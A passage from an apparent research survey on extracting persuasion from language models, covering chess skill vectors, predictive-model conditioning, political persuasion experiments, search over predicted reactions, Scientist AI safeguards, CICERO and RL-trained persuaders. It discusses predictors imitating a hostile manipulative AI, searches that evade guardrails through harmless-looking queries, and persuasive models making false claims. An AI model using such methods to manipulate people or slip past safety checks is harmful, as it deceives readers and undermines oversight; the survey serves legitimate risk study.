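Chess provides good evidence for this kind of inference, and skill is much easier to measure there than in persuasion. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million games played by people on the website Lichess. The training data contained only the moves, not the players' Elo ratings, which estimate strength from past results.

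Even so, a linear probe on the larger model's activations distinguished players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050 with 90.5 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3 percent.

To test whether the model uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted its average activations over 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference is a "skill vector" that one can add to the model's activations or subtract from them during play. The model played against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, and each of the larger model's win rates comes from 5,000 games.

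| Start of the game | Model unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Random moves look like beginners' play. Karvonen suggests that the model therefore predicts further weak moves, even though it could play better. Adding the vector after random moves multiplied the model's win rate by 2.6, but adding it from a normal position helped little. The training games had an average rating of 1,690, which is above the model's own level, so a normal opening may already lead the model to play near its best.

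This experiment supports the mixture account in a pure predictor, but persuasion is a harder case. Karvonen changed the activations directly, whereas someone with only a prompt has to change the model's estimate of skill through the text. Chess moves also reveal a player's strength fairly quickly, while a leaflet may reveal very little about how persuasive its author is, especially if the training data do not show how readers reacted.

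### Observations and facts

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what a user can specify through a prompt. It compares a language model to a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. The prompt fixes part of what the camera has recorded, and the model predicts the rest.

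A predictor can be conditioned only on observations, which leaves the facts behind them uncertain. A camera may still show a diamond in a vault after a thief has taken it and put a screen in front of the lens. Likewise, a user can specify that a web page calls its author the country's best fundraiser, but not that the claim is true. The predictor's answer depends on how such pages usually come about. Many people who sell persuasion courses describe themselves this way, so a grand title could even lower the probability that the author is an expert.

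Hubinger and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's language model at the time. They gave it a heading that announced a full solution to the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. The model continued with an article saying that no single solution exists, as most articles with that heading probably would. When they changed the heading to that of a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on the problem, the model produced a purported solution. They point out that nobody could tell from the output whether it was the best the model could do.

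Persuasive messages raise the same difficulty. Conditioning a predictor on a famous persuader produces text that resembles that person's work, but the resemblance may be in the confident tone rather than in whatever moved the audience. We can find out which only by testing the text on readers.

More observations can narrow the possibilities. Hubinger and colleagues suggest attaching the date and web address to every training text, so that a user can later specify a reliable source. Independent reports on a text would also help, such as the write-up on a journal's website of a randomised trial of a campaign message. But the predictor may treat an implausible collection of observations as fiction. It may also treat the context as a prompt that somebody is writing for a language model, and continue writing the prompt.

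If Scientist AI worked as designed, it would remove part of this limit, because a user could specify in the context that someone is a skilled persuader, not just that they claim to be one. The result would then no longer depend on how often people lie about their skill, but it would still depend on how much can be learned from the training data about what skilled persuaders do.

### Asking for more than any human has done

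A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so in the example with two kinds of writer, the expected shift can never rise above 8 points, however strong the context. To exceed 8 points, the predictor would have to give weight to a writer more persuasive than any in its records.

According to Hubinger and colleagues, a predictor of the present will produce only what someone alive now could plausibly produce, even if it is capable of more. When the context demands something beyond that, other explanations for the text become more likely. They give the example of chess, where an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by human champions, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer.

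Suppose a context reports that a single message shifted opinion by 30 points, which no campaign has ever achieved. The predictor might weigh three explanations as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Explanation of the report | Relative weight | Probability | Shift from such a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human writer really did it | 1 | 0.1% | 30 points |
| An AI wrote the message | 100 | 9.1% | 10 points |
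| The report is exaggerated or fictional | 1,000 | 90.8% | 4 points |

Text sampled in this context would shift opinion by about 4.6 points on average, compared with 6.4 points for the believable byline, where the author had a 60 percent chance of being an expert. Asking for implausibly strong persuasion can therefore produce a less persuasive message than asking for the work of a competent professional.

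Conditioning a predictor on an author from the future raises a similar problem. Hubinger and colleagues asked an earlier GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, though, and an article rejected with the date 2050 might be accepted with 2100. They tentatively conclude that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

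They worry more about cases in which the predictor attributes the text to an AI. If it assigns some probability to the author being a hostile AI that wants to manipulate its readers, the output may imitate such an AI, and the person who requested the text would be the first to read it. They would therefore request only text that some conceivable human or group of humans could produce. They also suggest trying progressively less likely contexts and stopping when the measured results no longer improve. Stronger output may be possible beyond the human limit, but they don't consider that range safe.

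The point at which an AI becomes the more likely author has probably moved since 2023. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. Current training text would give a predictor more evidence that an AI wrote an unusually persuasive message, and more examples for predicting what an AI would write.

A predictor might also outdo the people it learned from if one changes how one samples from it, without mentioning an extraordinary author in the context. If writers make different mistakes, always choosing the most likely next step could avoid many of them. This method is unreliable for prose, however. When Hubinger and colleagues had davinci, an untuned OpenAI model, choose the most probable word at every step, it tended to repeat itself and recite memorised passages.

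The context could also describe a team that spent months researching one message, which would stay within the limits of what skilled persuaders can do. Such a team is plausible, and the model needs only seconds to write what the team might have produced, provided it knows the relevant facts.

These arguments make it doubtful that conditioning alone can reliably produce persuasion better than the best human work. But a swindler would not need superhuman persuasion to harm people if a model could supply what a top con artist would say next to each of a thousand victims.

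### Partisan roles and political consultants

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 is more persuasive when it writes as a partisan. The model wrote messages of about 190 words for and against three positions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. In some conditions, it took on the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican without naming a party, and in others it had no partisan role. Eight professional political consultants wrote messages on the same positions. The 4,955 American participants, about half from each party, each read either three messages by one type of author or no messages.

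The role made little difference. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party did 1.2 points better than messages without a role when they argued for a position and 1.3 points worse when they argued against one, but neither difference was statistically significant. But messages in the voice of the reader's own party beat those in the other party's voice in two of the six combinations of issue and side, by 4.3 points for the claim that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points against vaccine mandates.

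GPT-4 without a role outperformed the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and by 2.4 points when arguing against one. But its advantage came from arguments associated with the political right, and all eight consultants were Democrats. On arguments associated with the left, the consultants and the model were about equally persuasive. The consultants may also have been at a disadvantage because they often work in teams over weeks and do not usually write messages of 8 to 12 sentences.

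The weak effect of the role is only limited evidence against the mixture account, because a prompt that changes the speaker from a neutral writer to a Republican need not make the speaker better at persuading. The impersonation was also unconvincing, as readers identified the intended party only 46 percent of the time. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what partisans think, or that training on human ratings may have reduced each party's range of opinions to a stereotype. If training on ratings is the cause, a pure predictor might play the role better.

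### Strategy prompts, training and size

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compares several ways of making a model more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for positions chosen in advance on a total of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A model's effect is the difference from a control group that had no such conversation.

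The accepted manuscript of the *Science* study gives most of the baselines for judging how large the gains are. All figures in the table are points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Gain | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) | 7.3 |
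| Choosing the reply with the best predicted effect, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same selection, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer instead of older release of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |

A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

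The basic prompt was an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The prompt to supply facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive, so a direct request for skill does not bring out everything a model can do. Other strategies from persuasion research did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal stories.

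Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained Meta's open Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. If fine-tuning works like conditioning, these models should have behaved more like successful persuaders. Their persuasiveness hardly changed, although the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points.

One possible reason is that a large change of opinion is stronger evidence about the listener than about the speaker. Suppose 12 percent of experts' conversations and 10 percent of other people's change opinions enough to be selected. Selecting those conversations raises the share of experts from 5 percent to only 5.9 percent. A model that imitates this selection learns how conversations go with people who are easy to persuade. The study does not test this explanation, but the problem would affect anyone who conditions on success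 instead of on known skill.

Choosing among candidate replies worked much better for the open models. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 to about 9 points, roughly level with the older release of GPT-4o.

Personalisation had a small effect, adding at most one point however the researchers did it. The simplest version included the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it in the prompt. More elaborate versions trained the models on such material and nine further items, such as age and party. The small effect is consistent with the earlier evidence that models predict average reactions better than differences between people.

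Factual claims seem to account for much of the persuasive effect. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasive effect, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in that effect between conditions.

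Many of the extra claims were wrong. Overall, 81 percent of claims counted as accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive conditions. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under the prompt for facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. The newer release was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with 29.7 percent of its claims inaccurate.

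The errors do not appear to make the model more persuasive. When the researchers instructed the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, inaccurate claims became slightly more common, but persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which was not a significant change. The errors may occur because a model that has to produce many supporting facts quickly runs out of true ones. If so, an honest Predictor could work fairly well, since it could supply many accurate facts and leave the user to assemble them into an argument.

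A later study casts doubt on how widely the advantage of factual prompts applies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same prompt in an experiment with 12,988 participants on the US minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured how many percentage points a conversation added to the share of people on the side the model argued for.

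| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt for facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

Each figure has a standard error of a little over one point, so the three gains could be due to chance, though the fall for GPT-4.1 is less likely to be. Chen and colleagues conclude from this and a second experiment with newer models that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT. A strategy prompt that works for one model may therefore fail with another, so someone who wants a persuasive message has to test the prompt and model together.

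### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A prompt can also give the model information to use in its arguments. In the mixture formula, such information mainly changes what a speaker with a given skill would say, rather than how skilled the speaker is likely to be. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes an experiment that varied this information. A chatbot based on GPT-4 advised 113 people on how to divide resources among options for fitness, nutrition and investment. The experiment measured how far people changed their allocation to match the chatbot's recommendation.

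The chatbot's prompt could include three kinds of knowledge. Knowledge of the user covered demographics, how readily the person conformed, how much the task mattered to them, and transcripts of earlier conversations. Knowledge of the context included details of the training plans, foods or investments. Self-knowledge was a description of the chatbot's personality as outgoing, conscientious, assertive, expressive and emotionally stable.

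Knowledge of the user and knowledge of the context each made the chatbot more persuasive. People thought better of the chatbot, then of its message, and moved their allocation further. The chatbot's knowledge of itself had no significant effect. Without details of the context, it sometimes made up its recommendations.

The personality description comes closest to conditioning on a skilled persuader, so its failure is consistent with the weak effect of partisan roles. But Vonschallen and colleagues warn that the sample was small and the personality prompt was a weaker intervention than the other two. An assertive, outgoing speaker also isn't necessarily a skilled persuader.

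The benefit of knowing the user seems to conflict with the small effect of personalisation in the much larger political study. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because advice about someone's own diet or savings has to fit that person, while many arguments about a tax are the same for everybody. Transcripts of earlier conversations are also more informative than age and party. The study that found the benefit had only 113 participants, so its result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

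### Assistants and pure predictors

None of these persuasion experiments used a pure predictor. The commercial models had all had extensive further training as assistants. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues use the label "Base" to mean only that a model had no special training in persuasion. The open models in that category had learned to chat from 100,000 general conversations, and the commercial ones were the versions their developers sell.

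Assistant training could hide the effect of conditioning. Suppose it makes the model write like an expert 55 percent of the time by default. In the two-writer example, a context that raises this to 60 percent increases the average shift from 6.2 to 6.4 points, while the same context raises a pure predictor's average from 4.2 to 6.4. An experiment on the assistant would find almost no effect, even though conditioning has a large effect on the predictor. The weak results for roles and personalities are therefore poor evidence about what a pure predictor would do.

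The successes may not carry over to a pure predictor either. An assistant asked for a persuasive message writes one, but a pure predictor continues the document the request appears in. That document might be a school worksheet, in which case the likely continuation is another exercise or a pupil's essay. The user would have to build a context in which a skilled person's message comes next. The 3.5-point gap between two releases of GPT-4o thought to be equal in size also shows how much an assistant's persuasiveness can depend on its later training.

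The open models provide the best indirect evidence about predictors. Their effect on opinions grew by 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training. They all received the same modest chat training afterward, so the larger models' advantage probably comes from what they learned as predictors. Some of it could come from larger models gaining more from the chat training.

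A direct test would give an untuned model contexts that differ only in the evidence about the author's skill, then show the resulting messages to randomly assigned readers. Repeating the test with the assistant version of the same model would show how much the later training changes the effect.

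## Searching over predicted reactions for the most effective message

A persuader can use a predictor to choose a message without having it write one. The persuader collects candidate messages, uses the predictor to forecast how the target would react to each, and sends the one with the most favorable predicted reaction. The candidates can come from a chatbot, a freelance copywriter or an old sales manual. In the alarm example, the seller could insert a hundred replies into the transcript, one at a time, and compare the predicted probabilities that the hesitant customer buys before the call ends.

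Conditioning a model on a skilled author produces, at best, what such authors write on average. Search keeps only the few candidates with the best predicted reactions, so it can find a good message among mediocre writers' drafts if the predictions are accurate enough to identify it.

### How much a search gains

Suppose the effects of the candidates on the target's opinion follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The forecasts are also normally distributed, and their correlation with the true effects is r. A message whose forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast then has an expected effect rσz above that of the average message. The highest of N forecasts is, on average, as many standard deviations above the mean as the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables, written m(N). The expected gain over a randomly chosen candidate is therefore

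gain = r × σ × m(N).

With 100 candidates, m(N) is 2.51. If σ is 2 points on a 100-point scale, a predictor with r = 0.4 gives a gain of 0.4 × 2 × 2.51 = 2.0 points, and one with r = 0.8 gives 4.0 points.

| Candidates | Expected maximum | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

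Doubling the predictor's accuracy doubles the gain, while going from 100 to 10,000 candidates increases it by only about half. In the earlier example of campaign writers, ordinary messages shifted opinions by 4 points and experts' messages by 8. If the effects of ordinary messages have a standard deviation of 2 points, the message that the more accurate predictor ranks highest out of 100 would shift opinions by 8 points, as much as an expert's.

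The r in this formula measures how well the predictor ranks candidates written for the same purpose and target. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 with survey experiment results is a different quantity, because those experiments covered many topics and their effects probably varied more than those of a hundred versions of one sales pitch. If one chatbot writes all the candidates, they may also be so similar that σ is small and choosing among them gains little.

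Search can work without any knowledge of the individual. Suppose half of the variance in messages' effects is shared across people and half depends on the person. A predictor that captures the shared half perfectly and none of the rest has an r of √0.5, or about 0.71. With 100 candidates and a σ of 2 points, the persuader gains 3.5 points by sending everyone the message with the highest predicted effect.

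### Overestimated messages

A message can get the highest forecast because it works or because the predictor overestimates it, so choosing the highest forecast also selects for errors. Suppose each forecast is the true effect plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.4 with the forecasts, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest of 100 forecasts is then about 12.5 points above the mean, but that message's true effect is only about 2 points above the mean.

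A calibrated predictor would correct for this by shrinking every forecast's distance from the average, here to 16 percent of the original. The ranking would stay the same, so the persuader would choose the same message but have a realistic estimate of its effect.

Shrinking does not help if a few candidates have much larger errors than the rest, and searching more candidates can then make the result worse. Suppose one candidate in a hundred contains an odd phrase that makes the predictor forecast an enormous effect, although the message is average. For all other candidates, r is 0.8. A search over 10 candidates has a 90 percent chance of containing no such message, and the average gain is 2.2 points. With 100 candidates, the chance falls to 37 percent and the average gain to 1.5 points. With 1,000, the search almost certainly picks a flawed message and gains nothing.

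A search guided by the prompted Qwen3 8B, for example, would probably have produced too many headlines with question marks, which tended to lose in the Upworthy tests.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call such errors "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality. They blame the usual training method, which can settle on one explanation of the data when others fit equally well. Scientist AI is supposed to average over the explanations instead. Suppose three theories are equally plausible, and one gives an unusual pitch a 60 percent chance of success while the other two give it 6 percent. The average is 24 percent, so the search is less likely to select that pitch.

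Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that, with enough computation, unjustified confidence becomes very rare across users' queries, but they acknowledge that any finite amount of training may leave some answers overconfident. This is a bigger problem for search than for ordinary use, because a persuader submits many queries and acts on the most extreme answer. A campaign can protect itself by testing its five best messages on a small random sample of voters before sending one to everybody.

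### Predicting the effect of an intervention

As with the eager and reluctant customers earlier, sellers' habit of suiting the tactic to the customer can mislead a search, and can even make a useful tactic look harmful. Suppose half of the alarm company's existing customers are about to leave and half are content, and sellers mostly offer discounts to those who seem about to leave.

| Customer | Sellers offer a discount | Stays if offered | Stays if not offered |
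|---|---|---|---|
| About to leave | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Content | 10% | 95% | 90% |

The discount makes both kinds of customer more likely to stay. But in the company's records, only 54.5 percent of customers who received an offer stayed, compared with 84 percent of those who did not. A search that used these rates would never select the discount.

The records give the probability of a reaction R when sellers were observed to use tactic T:

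P(R | T) = Σ P(R | T, C) × P(C | T), summed over kinds of customer C.

The persuader needs the probability of R if someone uses T regardless of the customer. Causal inference writes this as an intervention, do(T):

P(R | do(T)) = Σ P(R | T, C) × P(C), summed over kinds of customer C.

The two formulas differ only in how much weight they give each kind of customer. Among customers who received an offer, 90 percent were about to leave, but only half of all customers are, and offering everyone the discount would not change that. The second formula gives 72.5 percent with the discount and 60 percent without it, so the correct advice is to offer it.

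Ordinary forecasts are enough when the context shows what kind of customer the message is for. Otherwise, the candidate message can skew a text predictor's forecast by implying something about the customer. For example, a reply that offers 60 percent off suggests that the customer has already refused several times, so the predictor may predict a worse reaction.

A searcher can sometimes avoid the problem by describing a randomised trial in the model's context and asking how participants reacted to each message. Because such a trial assigns messages at random, the message a person received is unrelated to what that person is like, so the reaction rate observed for each message is also the rate that sending it would produce. GPT-4's successful forecasts of survey experiments were of this kind.

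### Search with Scientist AI

According to Bengio and colleagues, recording text as communication acts favours explaining what people say over imitating it. Conditioning on a skilled persuader should therefore be less effective unless the user reconstructs the text word by word.

A user can still search for the most effective message, because a person's reaction is a fact about the world. The statement "The customer agreed to buy during this call" is either true or false, and a user can ask for its probability given each candidate reply. The Predictor never has to write or recommend a pitch. It keeps no memory between queries, but the user can record the forecasts in a spreadsheet.

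The design would make search more reliable in some respects. In the 2026 paper, the Predictor averages over causal models, which specify how each variable depends on its causes. Bengio and colleagues require its answers to be correct when a query treats the release of one of its own predictions as an intervention. Adding the intervention to the query may change the Predictor's estimates about the future, but not about the past. The same rule would solve the discount problem, because a discount offered as a result of a search is not evidence that the customer was about to leave.

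The paper's formal language does not yet include queries about interventions, and Bengio and colleagues leave a full treatment to future work. They suggest teaching the Predictor to answer such queries with examples generated from fragments of causal models.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also warn that requests for action plans may bring back some of the risks of AI agents even without a reward, because sampling high-probability plans may resemble maximising a reward. For example, the alarm company's two closings succeed 30 and 10 percent of the time when sellers choose between them by coin toss. If a user asks which closing the seller used, given that the customer bought, the answer is the first with 75 percent probability, so a sample is usually the better tactic. If the user raises both success rates to the fourth power before sampling, the first closing comes up 99 percent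 of the time, which is almost the same as searching for the best one. Bengio and colleagues note that adjusting the "temperature" of the sampling networks they propose has a comparable effect and can turn the networks into approximate optimisers.

The same passage of the 2025 paper mentions loopholes, which may appear when a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules. For example, a search for the most effective message that contains no false statement may find one that still misleads the customer.

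Bengio and colleagues propose two countermeasures: hypothetical queries, in which the AI's output has no influence on reality, and a guardrail. The hypothetical queries are designed to stop a hidden goal in the AI from shaping events, but they do little against a human persuader who reads the forecast and then acts on it. A guardrail may not catch a search, because each query is only about how likely one customer is to buy after one remark and can look harmless. The 2026 paper describes a general version of this problem, in which individually acceptable answers add up to a larger effect, but leaves whoever deploys the system to decide how to limit the total.

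The design makes imitation less useful for extracting persuasion strategies but leaves search possible, and its handling of interventions and uncertainty would improve the forecasts that search depends on. The main limit on search would be the data. If the records contain little about how people respond to a new kind of pitch, an honest Predictor should give similar forecasts for every version of it, so choosing among them would gain little. All this depends on training a Predictor that comes close to its target.

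### Prediction and planning in CICERO

*Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (2022) describes CICERO, a system built by researchers at Meta to play the board game Diplomacy. CICERO combines predictions of other people with a search for good moves. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they don't have to keep their promises.

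A model trained on human games predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm searched for moves that would do well against those predictions. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the planned moves.

CICERO also filtered its messages by their predicted effect. It estimated how the other players would act after reading each candidate message and discarded those that would worsen its own expected result. In 127 test situations, expert players preferred the messages that passed the filter to those that failed it 62 percent of the time. This advantage is modest, and the test measured the experts' opinions rather than how recipients acted.

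In 40 online games with 82 human players, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. But success in Diplomacy depends on choosing good moves as well as on persuading people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) reports about two dozen further games between CICERO and people. CICERO again outplayed its opponents, but the study attributed this to strategy and found it weak at persuasion and deception. CICERO's record therefore shows that predictions of human behaviour can support successful planning against real people, but it gives little evidence of how much the choice of message contributed.

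### Training a persuader on simulated listeners

Running a new search for each message takes many queries. A developer can instead do the searching during training, by rewarding a model whenever its message changes a simulated listener's mind. The trained model can then produce a message with one query. It is no longer a pure predictor, because its training selects outputs for their effect on a listener.

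*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested this approach. It starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a sender can influence a receiver by controlling what the receiver learns. The sender can benefit even though the receiver updates correctly on the information and knows how the sender selects it.

Suppose 30 percent of homes have a serious security weakness, and people buy an alarm if they think there is at least a 50 percent chance that theirs does. If the alarm company inspects every home and reports the exact result, 30 percent buy. But it could design a less precise inspection that flags every weak home and three in seven sound ones. Flagged homes make up 60 percent of the total, and half of them are weak. Even owners who know exactly how the inspection works have just enough reason to buy if their home is flagged, so sales double.

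The owners' average estimate of the chance of a weakness is still 30 percent. In 60 percent of homes, the owner now thinks the chance is 50 percent, and in the other 40 percent the owner knows there is no weakness. A sender can never change the average belief of people who start with correct beliefs and update them correctly. It can only spread their beliefs out so that more of them cross the threshold for acting.

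Cheng and You used language models as both sender and receiver. They took claims from four collections of human debates and arguments, and had the receiver rate each claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The sender argued for the claim in one message or over three rounds. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest sender they tested, raised the ratings of an 8-billion-parameter Llama receiver by an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three.

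They then trained a small Llama sender with 3 billion parameters on about 2,700 cases, using reinforcement learning with the improvement in the Llama receiver's position as the reward. They compared two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and also tested the trained senders on two receivers not used in training. The table gives the average gain over three rounds.

| Receiver | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
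|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

After training, the small sender performed close to the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which gained 0.42 points, but far below DeepSeek-R1. The small sender also became more persuasive to the two new receivers, so it had not merely learned the weaknesses of one model. But the improvement with Qwen was small, and in a single round the trained sender gained only 0.03 points against the receiver it had trained on.

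The choice of receiver mattered far more than the training. Replacing Llama with Mistral raised the untrained sender's gain by 1.13 points, while training raised it by at most 0.33. According to the theory, such large gains may reflect gullible receivers. A receiver's average rating over many claims should hardly move if its ratings simply followed its beliefs, it started from sound beliefs, and it allowed for the fact that the sender always argues in favour.

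### From simulated listeners to people

Cheng and You did not test their trained sender on people. They recruited 45 participants to read 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama receiver and judge the receiver's decisions. The judgments supported the view that the receiver's changes of position were reasonable in direction and size. But someone may find a listener's change of position reasonable without being persuaded by the argument themselves. Cheng and You also cite an earlier study in which models' ratings of arguments' persuasiveness did not agree well with human judgments.

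A result from Moore, Goodman and colleagues also gives reason to expect some of the gains to disappear. The naive persuader they tested won over an ordinary prompted model but not their more human-like listener, so training against the ordinary model would have rewarded the naive approach. Testing the sender on a second language model may not reveal the mistake, because many chatbots were trained similarly and may be agreeable in the same way.

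The best evidence that selection works on people comes from the large British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in which a scoring model chose among candidate replies during real conversations. The gain was almost four times as large for open models as for commercial ones. If the number of candidates was the same, the gain formula implies that r × σ differed by the same factor. The commercial models' replies may have varied less in quality (a smaller σ), or the scoring model may have ranked them less accurately (a smaller r).

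The scoring model in that study was trained on the opinion changes of real participants, so its success is evidence that search can work with a predictor trained on human reactions. It doesn't show whether a language model playing the listener would do as well. Campaigns and companies that run randomised message tests already have the kind of data on human reactions needed to train a predictor. A swindler without those data would have to rely on a simulated listener or learn from how each victim responds.

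## Measured uplift on beliefs and donations

To measure persuasion uplift, researchers randomly assign people either to contact with the model or to some alternative, then compare the two groups. If Y is the outcome, M contact with the model and A the alternative, then

uplift = E[Y | do(M)] − E[Y | do(A)],

where E is the average over people. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates this quantity.

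### Choosing the alternative

Suppose 5 percent of the people on the alarm company's list buy an alarm if nobody contacts them, 8 percent buy after a chat with a new employee, 12 percent after a chat with the best seller and 14 percent after a chat with a language model. The model's uplift is 9 percentage points against no contact, 6 against the new employee and 2 against the best seller. If the new employee sells to 11 percent of people when the model's suggestions appear on her screen during the chat, the uplift is 3 points against the same employee working alone.

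The comparison with no contact shows whether the model's output works on real people, which is the second test of extractability. The comparison with the new employee shows how much an unskilled person would gain by handing the conversation to the model. The comparison with the best salesperson shows whether the model outperforms people a company could already hire.

Giving the employee suggestions is most like a strategy query, because she has to act on the answer herself. When the model does the persuading, its speed and patience contribute to the result, along with its knowledge of persuasion. A user who pastes the model's messages into a chat window benefits from all three, but a canvasser at the door can use only what she can remember and say. In most experiments the model itself has done the persuading, so the results don't separate the effect of its knowledge from the effects of its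 speed and patience.

### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, is a demanding comparison with experts that also partly separates knowledge from delivery. They preregistered four experiments, ran them between October 2025 and May 2026, and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders were 295 humans and six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

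In the first three experiments, participants rated their attitude to one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated their attitude again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes and six turns. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political subject. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

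The human persuaders included ordinary members of the survey platform Prolific, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, elite debaters, and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and could win £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

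The AI shifted attitudes more than every other group did. In the first two experiments, it shifted them by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group, 6.0 points more than the elite debaters did. In the third, the canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 points relative to the control group, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than that, or about 13 points in total.

Human persuaders within a group differed little in persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.7 points between individuals, so a debater three standard deviations above the elite average would still have been about 4 points behind the AI. In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with the AI, but the AI remained more persuasive even under pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

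The AI's lead is limited as evidence about stored strategy because the researchers instructed every model to persuade with information, which an earlier experiment had found most effective, while the human persuaders chose their own approach. In 71 percent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI's lead over them was again 6.0 points, so the humans' choice of approach does not seem to explain why they lost.

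### Donations to Save the Children

Participants can change their answer on a rating scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, or had an unrelated conversation. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. AppcoUK had experience fundraising for the charity, having raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

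The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the two effects is more precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave 12.9 pence more on average than the canvassers' donors.

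The researchers again supplied the strategy. They told Claude to explain concretely what an individual donation achieves, an approach that previous research had found effective at getting people to act. The result shows that the model could carry out this strategy very well, but not that it would have chosen this strategy if asked for the best way to raise money.

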